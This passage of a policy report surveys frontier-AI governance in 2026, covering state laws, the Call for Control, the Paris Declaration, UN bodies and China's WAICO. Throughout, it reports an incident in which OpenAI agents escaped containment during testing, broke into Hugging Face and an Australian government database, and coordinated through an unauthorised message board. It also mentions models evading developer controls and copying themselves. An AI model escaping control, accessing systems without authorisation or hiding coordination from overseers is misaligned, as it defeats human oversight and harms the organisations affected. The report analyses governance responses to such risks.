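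State legislatures have done more. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and places the strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small amount for the largest companies.

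Unlike European rules, the law covers a company's internal use of models that it may never sell. But loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The July 2026 escape hurt nobody, so it might count only under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. New York passed its own frontier law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

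Trump wants to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

California is important to other governments because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. The safety frameworks it requires resemble those in the EU's Code of Practice, so a company can use much of the same work for both. This similarity arose without a treaty, which California could not have signed because the US Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. A foreign government that wants to influence American rules could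 still copy California's definitions, or persuade the state's legislators to adopt better ones.

### Why other governments' plans depend on Washington

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and all three have to obey American law. The European Union can inspect a model they sell in Europe, and Britain can test one they choose to hand over. Only the federal government and a few states have much practical power over a model that an American company keeps to itself. These unreleased models may matter most if developers increasingly use AI to build its successors.

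American control over chips extends beyond American companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and has them made in Taiwan, with machines from the Netherlands and other countries. The United States claims authority under its export rules over many foreign chips made with American technology. An international system that monitored large training runs through chips, as Belfield and Scher et al. propose, would therefore need American consent at almost every stage.

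The United States also depends on other countries to some extent. Helberg acknowledged that the knowledge to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may be in different countries. When the United States wants help against China from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, they could ask for something in return, such as access to American safety tests. They would have to ask together, because each relies on the United States for much more than chips.

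### What Washington still accepts

Despite its speeches, the administration has continued several kinds of cooperation. CAISI remains in the international measurement network, and American ministers have agreed to discuss technical standards in the G20. In June, Helberg saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), though he said the administration had not decided how to proceed. The United States has also not withdrawn its signature from the Council of Europe's convention.

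In each case, American officials decide what to share and no foreign body can give orders to an American company. Other governments have a reasonable chance of getting American agreement on test methods, a common format for incident reports, protection of model weights and direct warnings in an emergency. Plans for an international regulator, or for inspectors with a right to enter American laboratories, have almost no chance under this president. The American refusal to endorse the 2026 scientific report suggests that even a shared account of the risks is difficult to agree on if it might later justify common rules.

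## The 2026 declarations by coalitions of governments

The United States opposed new international bodies, so other governments could either wait for a different president or start without American consent. Two overlapping groups started in the autumn of 2026. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, and France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Neither text is legally binding. The Call's demands are bolder, but most are directed at people who did not sign it. The Paris Declaration contains milder promises, made by some of the companies that would have to keep them.

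### How the September call began

In early September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned on X about the speed of AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's head called for a slowdown. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began phoning other leaders. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

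The idea of a joint appeal came up at a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, planned as a discussion of the Arctic. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, agreed to lead it. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) describes a week of hectic calls to governments, because they wanted as much support as possible during the UN General Assembly's opening week. Støre also travelled to Canada to discuss the appeal with Prime Minister Mark Carney.

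The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. One of them, Ursula von der Leyen, signed as president of the European Commission. The text is probably so short because it was prepared in haste. Leaders as different as those of Germany, Kazakhstan and Kenya could hardly have agreed on definitions and deadlines in a week.

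### The three requests

The leaders start from the principle that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control". Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, repeated this principle in almost the same words the day after the launch, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders then make three requests.

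The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but they did not promise to pass a law requiring such testing. Without a law, testing is mandatory only under a company's own protocol, which the company can later rewrite, as Anthropic did with its safety framework in February 2026.

The leaders also want "qualified evaluators" to have "sufficient access", but do not define either term. An evaluator who can only ask a model questions may miss problems that someone with access to its parameters would find. The EU's rules on access are much more precise.

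Testing before release would not have prevented the kind of incident the leaders mention in their introduction, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A protocol would also need to cover how developers contain models during testing.

The second request is for governments and regional organisations such as the EU to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". The signatories could do much of this among themselves, but they set no date or format and did not define a serious incident. The call for access in every region probably helped attract Kenya and South Africa, which have no frontier developer and would otherwise get little from the text.

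The final request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Exploring an idea commits governments to little, so it would be difficult to accuse any of them of ignoring this request. Støre drew a parallel with nuclear technology and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the new institution might be weaker. The nuclear agency sends its own inspectors, while the new institution might only help others to verify. After a model had crossed a threshold, it would call a meeting, and governments would have to decide what to do.

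Norwegian experts called the appeal toothless. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), published by the broadcaster NRK, reports Professor Morten Goodwin's view that it had no real power. He is right that nobody has to obey it, so it can only matter through what governments do next. Seven weeks later, a partly different group cited it as groundwork for the Paris Declaration.

### From Evian to Paris

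France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and was working on its own plans, did not sign the Call at its launch. In the text published by the Élysée, the Paris signatories list "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts that prepared the way, together with the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September. They mention no decision from Evian, so the meeting's main contribution may have been to keep the subject on the G7's agenda.

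On the day the Call was launched, Støre said that the G7, under French leadership, was developing ideas for the next step. He saw a clear advantage in this route because a G7 agreement would include the United States. In October the G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI but did not commit even to a high-level expert group, leaving it as an option.

The meeting on 9 November was much broader than the G7. President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 heads of government, company chiefs and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video, as the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, opened. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, according to Stanciuc.

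Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* gives Macron's summary of the outcome: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Macron wrote that everyone had made commitments on these priorities, but fewer than half of the participants signed the text.

### Common evaluation

In the version published by the Dutch government, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to build on existing frameworks and say the international network of AI safety institutes could help make results easier to compare.

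The most useful promise is to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This promise is easier to check than most of the others because anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists. But the signatories set no deadline and did not agree on who decides what is sensitive.

A standard format would also have to record how testers set up each test, because the same model scored very differently under different instructions in the institutes' first joint exercise. A repository that listed only scores would mislead the small states that need it most, since they have few specialists who could spot the problem.

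### Accountability and the developers' promises

The signatories commit to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. This is the strongest wording in the declaration, but its effect depends on those standards. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the AI Act already imposes binding duties. Britain and Japan have so far passed no comparable law for frontier models, so the commitment requires little of developers there.

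The governments also recognised that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. They did not agree on who would pay or which country's courts would decide. Both questions would matter if, say, an American model running in a Norwegian data centre damaged a Canadian hospital.

Frontier developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluation has many more conditions. It applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could refuse a test as inappropriate or disproportionate, or because it had never allowed such a test before. When Anthropic declined to give the British institute a new model in September, for instance, it would probably not have broken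 this promise.

The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that let them stop any model operations "within their control", even while a model is still in training or available only to their own staff. The Call's request for testing mostly does not cover this period before release. A fail-safe mechanism might have helped OpenAI stop its escaped models sooner.

The developers promised to have a shutdown mechanism but did not agree when to use it. The Seoul commitments at least included a trigger, by referring to each company's own risk thresholds. The phrase "within their control" also limits the promise, because a developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, or a copy that a thief or the model itself has moved to someone else's computers. A shutdown mechanism therefore helps most early in an incident and does not help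 in the worst cases of loss of control.

Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means editing a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They promise no particular remedy and want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development, which is unsurprising given that the signatories include Mistral and Hugging Face, a host of open models. On internal governance, developers recognise the importance of continuous risk management and of protecting their own researchers, and they commit to "working on" a clear structure with independent oversight.

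### Alerts and whistleblowers

The signatories considered rapid alert systems essential. They recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information on serious cyberattacks, failures to control AI, and early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. The signatories did not set up a system, but saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

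Including early signs is sensible because governments may learn of a catastrophe from the news anyway, but they might learn that a model has tried to copy itself only if the developer reports it. These are also the warnings that developers have most reason to keep quiet, so a system that depends on voluntary reporting will probably miss some of the most important ones.

Governments made one concrete promise here, to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. The EU's AI Office already has one. Opening a channel is fairly easy, but protecting the people who use it is harder because that protection has to come from the law where they work. The Dutch government, for example, can't prevent a company in California from dismissing an employee who reports to The Hague.

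### What the wording binds anyone to do

| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Companies should make it "mandatory" | Developers will support it "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers "commit to implement" mechanisms |
| Test results | Governments should ensure access to "trusted evaluation" | Signatories "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings |
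| Incident reports | Governments should share them | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing them |
| International body | UN members should "explore creating" one | Signatories see value in "exploring whether" a mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments "commit to offer" channels |

The Paris text has weaker language on testing, incidents and institutions, probably because those who would have to comply helped to agree it. Government leaders did not need OpenAI's consent to call for mandatory testing in September, but they did need it for the Paris text in November. However, a company that signed has made a promise that journalists, customers and its own staff can quote back to it. OpenAI would have broken that promise if it turned out to have no way of stopping a model during training, whereas ignoring the Call would not have broken any promise.

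The preamble of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as matters needing immediate results. The French and Dutch versions also list verification. None of the three commitments that follow includes an international way to verify anything, so the addition has had no practical effect yet.

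### Who signed

Stanciuc reported that 21 countries and the European Commission had backed the Call by 22 September, but that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. These six include several of the largest AI powers. The Call remained open for endorsement after that date.

The lists of Paris signatories differ. The Canadian list of 9 November has six states and ten companies, and is marked as still being updated. The Dutch list of 10 November has nine states and nine companies. It adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI for reasons that are unclear. Early reports that Japan's prime minister had not signed match the Canadian list, but the Dutch list includes her government. News articles were still giving the Canadian numbers on the evening of 10 November, several hours after the Dutch list appeared.

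| Government | Call for Control (21–22 September 2026) | Paris Declaration (list of 10 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Did not sign | Signed |
| United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| European Commission | Signed | Did not sign |
| Germany | Signed | Did not sign |
| France | Did not sign | Signed |
| Italy | Not on the launch list | Did not sign |
| Spain | Signed | Did not sign |
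| Netherlands | Signed | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Did not sign | Signed |
| Singapore | Signed | Did not sign |
| China | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Bahrain, Canada, Finland and Norway also signed both texts, which makes Canada the only G7 country to do so. Missing signatures do not necessarily reflect disagreement. Germany and Singapore had already supported stronger language on testing in September, so they are unlikely to have found the Paris text too strict. They may not have been at the meeting, or may not have signed by the following day. France and Britain were each preparing their own initiatives when the Call appeared, which could explain why they did not join a list headed by Norway.

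The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important, because they develop some of the strongest models. Black Forest Labs and Synthesia are known for generating images and video, so a promise about frontier models requires less of them. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and no Chinese developer did. The Canadian list also has four research and policy organisations, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio.

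Dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, joined a separate declaration on protecting children from AI at the Paris Peace Forum, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). It is easy to confuse this declaration with the Paris Declaration and so think the latter has broader support than it does.

### The missing risk limits

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the Paris text for lacking shared risk limits. A risk limit is a level of danger above which nobody may train or release a model. Without one, governments can use a common evaluation to measure how dangerous a model is, but they have no agreed response to the result. Suppose two developers find that their models can guide a novice through most of the steps to make a pathogen. One could cancel the release while the other added a filter and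 released its model, and both would comply with the declaration.

The signatories do not appear to have answered CeSIA publicly. They could reasonably say that limits require measurements that everyone trusts, which the common framework is meant to provide. A numerical limit chosen now might also be wrong within a year. This defence is weaker for limits that need no precise measurement, such as a requirement that a developer stop a training run if the model copies itself outside the developer's systems.

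The defence has also become less convincing with time, since ministers first promised proposals on risk thresholds in Seoul in May 2024. CeSIA's criticism is therefore fair, although fewer companies would probably have joined a declaration with strict limits. Whether that would have been worse depends on how much one values OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises on shutdown.

### Leading without Washington and Beijing

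Støre admits that progress depends heavily on what China and the United States do. Asked about Trump's opposition to more regulation, he replied that one can't begin by giving up. Middle powers also have some leverage, because together they have customers, laws and testers that developers need.

Governments can use their buying power immediately, for example by refusing to buy a model for hospitals or tax offices unless the developer provides independent test results and promises to report serious flaws. Most users of the leading American platforms live abroad, so developers have good reason to accept such terms. But no single middle power buys enough to insist on them, and a ministry that already depends on one supplier will find it hard to stop buying from it.

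Laws on market access reach further because they also cover sales to private customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns $50 billion a year, $10 billion of it in the coalition's countries. It would spend $50 million on required tests rather than lose that $10 billion. But if the coalition demanded a long halt to training, and the developer expected to lose $25 billion a year to rivals, leaving those countries would cost less than complying. The coalition can therefore impose tests and reports much more easily than a pause. Market access laws also give the coalition no leverage over a model that the developer uses only internally.

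Testing capacity is the middle powers' best asset. At least eight of the ten members of the international testing network signed one of the two texts, if the Commission's signature counts for the EU. They could divide the work, accept each other's results and share them with countries that have no testing institute. But they have no guaranteed access to the models they would test, as the White House's intervention against British testing showed in September.

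Another proposal is for mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) summarises a plan for this by Bengio and others, who warn that countries without their own leading models or the hardware to train them will have to choose between "dependence and weakness". A jointly owned developer would give its members a model that no foreign government could withhold and some influence over how the industry works.

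The plan would be expensive, and the members would have to agree on who controls the model. It would also add a competitor to a race that many of the same governments consider too fast. That might be acceptable if the new developer followed stricter rules than its rivals, but its owners would be under pressure to relax them whenever it fell behind. Sharing computing power is a more modest start. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway included it in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), along with defence, AI security and international governance.

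Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the UK wants to take international standards to the G20 in 2027 and hopes for a Manchester Compact there. That would put the middle powers' ideas before both the US and China, but either could veto them. A smaller group would avoid the veto but leave out the governments that could order an inspection of an unreleased American or Chinese model.

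The middle powers' strongest leverage for changing this may be their place in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands signed both texts and Japan signed the second, but neither linked exports to safety in doing so. A week later, Combs reports, Japan, Britain and Singapore joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration. That gives them some help to offer in a bargain. South Korea and Taiwan, whose support would strengthen any demand to link the two, were on neither the Call's launch list nor the Paris list of 10 November.

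## The United Nations and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

Most governments signed neither of the autumn declarations, and few of them have a frontier developer, a chip industry or a testing institute to bargain with. They do have a seat at the UN, which has 193 members. Since 2025 the UN has had two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and an annual forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China describes the UN as the main channel for governing AI, but in July 2026 it and 28 other countries founded a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai.

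### Two UN bodies with narrow mandates

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to create both bodies. Eleven months later they settled the details by adopting the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. Agreement was probably easier because neither body may deal with military AI or tell governments what to do.

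The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals. The secretary-general recommends 40 experts from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The nationality rule stops the United States and China from dominating the panel, but it also limits how many members can come from the two countries where most frontier developers work.

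The panel reviews existing research in an annual report and shorter briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the scientists can warn that methods for controlling AI are falling behind but cannot recommend a law requiring tests. The resolution does not give them access to a developer's models or internal data.

The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Governments discuss AI there with companies, scientists and campaigners, and two co-chairs write a summary. The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which is the closest the process comes to a negotiation. The results will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members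 may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

Neither body received new money from the UN's regular budget, as Camelli and de Mooij point out. The Assembly invited states, companies and foundations to contribute, provided the contributions are public. Delegates from poor countries, whom the forum is largely meant to benefit, may therefore need a donor to pay for their travel.

### The first report and the first Dialogue

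The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of the panel's first report. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged. The report documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

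The panel argued that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The co-chairs still declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Their caution is understandable, since the panel answers to 193 governments, but it leaves readers with the hardest step, deciding which policies to adopt.

Much of the report covers the same ground as the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also leads. The UN version has a wider mandate, because the General Assembly appointed its members, and includes more on who has the power to shape AI. The panel can also work faster than its annual reports suggest. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that, by the time the Assembly opened in September, the panel had published an account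 of OpenAI's July escape, including the unauthorised message board the agents used to coordinate.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, and most other groups put safety first. At the meeting, an American adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the European Commission's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

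Specialists who discussed the Dialogue with Tanner and colleagues two weeks later were moderately positive. Several saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, but others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. The Dialogue produced no commitments because its mandate did not allow any.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

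The Security Council has only 15 members, and its decisions can bind every UN member, whereas the General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France called the September 2026 meeting, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

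France argued that the UN Security Council, which is responsible for war and peace, should discuss AI because the technology makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, added that the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a defence, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports.

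Four outsiders made proposals. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), except for Bengio's call for licensing, which comes from Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

| Speaker | Incidents | Standards and tests | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Common definition and shared reporting | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Licences for frontier AI |
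| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast, accurate reporting and classification | Common measures of capability and risk | Secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter to global security | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways to verify commitments | Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of agents' actions | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosure | More open-source AI |

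All four wanted better incident reporting. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had learned of it only months later, according to a headline in The News International. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Delangue's company, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. A full record of those actions would help other companies recognise a similar attack, but it could also teach attackers how to carry one out.

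Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons is the easiest proposal for states to accept, because most have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. But that treaty has no inspectors, so a ban would add little without the verification he also asked for.

The speakers differed more on who should decide whether a model is safe. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be monitored and kept safe. If each company judges its own evidence, his position resembles the Seoul commitments. Under Bengio's licensing scheme, a public authority would judge the evidence. Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He is right that no law forces them to hurry, but a company that slowed down alone would still risk falling behind its competitors.

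The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, gave opposing replies. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to countries forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and making others take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", recommended open-source models, and wanted technology companies to accept public regulation.

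Neither position rules out warnings about accidents. The United States and China agreed that same month to set up an incident channel, so both governments seem to accept such warnings, at least between themselves. Other countries would receive them only if one of the two passed them on.

Chinese developers were less visible than their American competitors. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council, but Xinhua mentions neither in its summary. As a Chinese state agency, Xinhua would probably have reported a speech by either company.

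The UN Security Council could in theory order every country to report serious incidents, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

### The founding agreement in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before President Xi Jinping opened the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The Asian signatories include Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's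 *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures brought the total to at least 34.

The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technology among the objectives.

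The organisation's internal structure is much less clear. China Daily gives the location of the headquarters but mentions no council, secretariat or voting rules, and no duty to test models, report incidents or limit dangerous capabilities. The best clue to WAICO's work on risk comes from the proposal stage, when the Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Guidelines would make WAICO more like the Hiroshima process than an inspectorate, even though a treaty created it.

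### A public good or a rival bloc

China presents WAICO as a service to countries that others have neglected. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and objected to "overstretching" national security, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that he promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather. The training offer is quite small, at about eight people per country a year if divided among the 118 countries that have had no part in international AI initiatives.

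Chinese officials insist that WAICO does not compete with the UN. Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI policy at the foreign ministry, called the UN the "main channel" in August and asked for equal participation and decision-making for all countries. He also acknowledged in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo* (Sun, 2026) that some models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and he quoted Xi's demand that AI remain under human control "at all times". The Norwegian–Finnish call contains almost the same principle, but China has not signed it.

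Sceptics see WAICO as an emerging bloc. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group who attended the conference, called it China's answer to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition. Some specialists who met Tanner and colleagues thought it was mostly for show, with no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. They also thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The remark about Africa is hard to reconcile with the ten African signatories, but the other criticisms are sound.

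The membership lists overlap. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO and also backed the September call, while Indonesia is in Japan's Friends Group. Such governments appear to be accepting offers from all sides. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which suggests he doesn't regard WAICO as a threat to the UN.

Still, China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its known members. That gives China a large advantage in writing any guidelines. Letting members test Chinese models and publish unfavourable results would be good evidence that WAICO is independent. If it mainly promotes Chinese technology, governments elsewhere will have little reason to trust its safety advice.

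### What lower-income states want

Barbados hosted a summit for poorer countries, the Special Summit on AI Safety, which ended on 23 November 2026 with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the participants' most practical idea, shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI.

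A shared pool makes sense because a small country may need a large cluster for only a few weeks a year and could not justify buying one. Its universities could use the pool to train a model in a local language, and its regulators could test an open-weight model before a hospital used it. The members would have to agree on who gets priority and who pays for electricity and replacement chips. They would still depend on the countries that make the chips, and the pool would not give them access to closed models.

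Capacity also means trained people and working institutions. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

The third demand is for influence. The UN panel traced the AI divide partly to unequal ability to shape how the technology develops, which cheaper subscriptions would not solve. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, which explains much of the UN's appeal to governments that the G7 never invites. A majority of poor countries could pass a resolution on frontier models, but it would not oblige a Californian company to do anything.

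The poorer states making these demands also care about safety. Participants in Bridgetown urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and wanted stronger institutions to respond to AI risks. But a government without access to advanced AI has reason to ask for access first. Wealthier countries that want its support for common rules will probably have to offer something in return.

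At the summit, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted to hold AI companies to account, as governments do with makers of aircraft and medicines. One weakness of the request is that his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to meet the deadline despite American objections.

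### Universal membership and small clubs

The strongest argument for the UN is legitimacy, because governments have a better reason to respect rules they helped write. Camelli and de Mooij, whose work Norway funded, argue that only the UN can bring all the regulators together with those who build AI and those it affects. They concede that the G7 and the OECD can move faster on technical standards.

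The G7 announced a code about five months after starting the Hiroshima process, whereas UN members held a Dialogue 22 months after promising one, and the first attempt at common understandings comes almost a year after that. Part of the delay allows wider consultation, but at the rate the panel found, an agent's ability to do software tasks could double several times in the meantime.

Small groups do not always make deeper commitments. The testing institutes compared their code and corrected each other's mistakes, which would be hard to organise among 193 governments, but the Hiroshima code is as voluntary as anything the UN has produced on AI. How deeply members commit depends on whether they trust each other with sensitive information and are willing to accept burdens. A small group has the advantage that it can leave out governments that would refuse, but on frontier AI those may be the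 governments whose cooperation matters most.

Camelli and de Mooij propose that governments negotiate a single roadmap with separate annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models and another for access to computing power. Poorer states could then support the evaluation framework in return for computing power, a bargain similar to the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a dispute over who pays for chips could delay agreement on evaluations.

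A looser division of labour looks more achievable by late 2027. One specialist who met with Tanner and colleagues compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions without creating new frameworks. For example, institutes could develop testing methods, and the UN could share them with countries that have no institute. The UN could also agree on a common definition of an AI incident and pass warnings to every member. This would need no inspectors or authority over American companies, so Washington would have less reason to oppose it. Developers, or the governments that supervise them, would still have to send the first warning.

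## Why governments disagree on specific approaches

Most governments that have joined an AI framework accept that developers should test powerful models and warn others about serious accidents. They start to disagree when negotiators have to specify who must act, when they must act, and who may check the result.

### Testing before release

The Hiroshima code of 2023, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that developers "should" test their systems at several points, "in particular before deployment", using both their own staff and outsiders. G7 members asked companies to follow the code while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

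The EU then made evaluation a legal duty for the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU's Code must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and take corrective action at once if they are not. But the Code's safety chapter is only "a way of complying" with the Act, according to a statement on the same site, so a developer can choose another method.

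American practice is stricter than the written policy. President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order also rules out using the section on this framework to create a compulsory licence. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order never directly mentions testing, and that it puts the Treasury and security agencies in the lead, while NIST, which houses the American testing centre, has only a consultative role.

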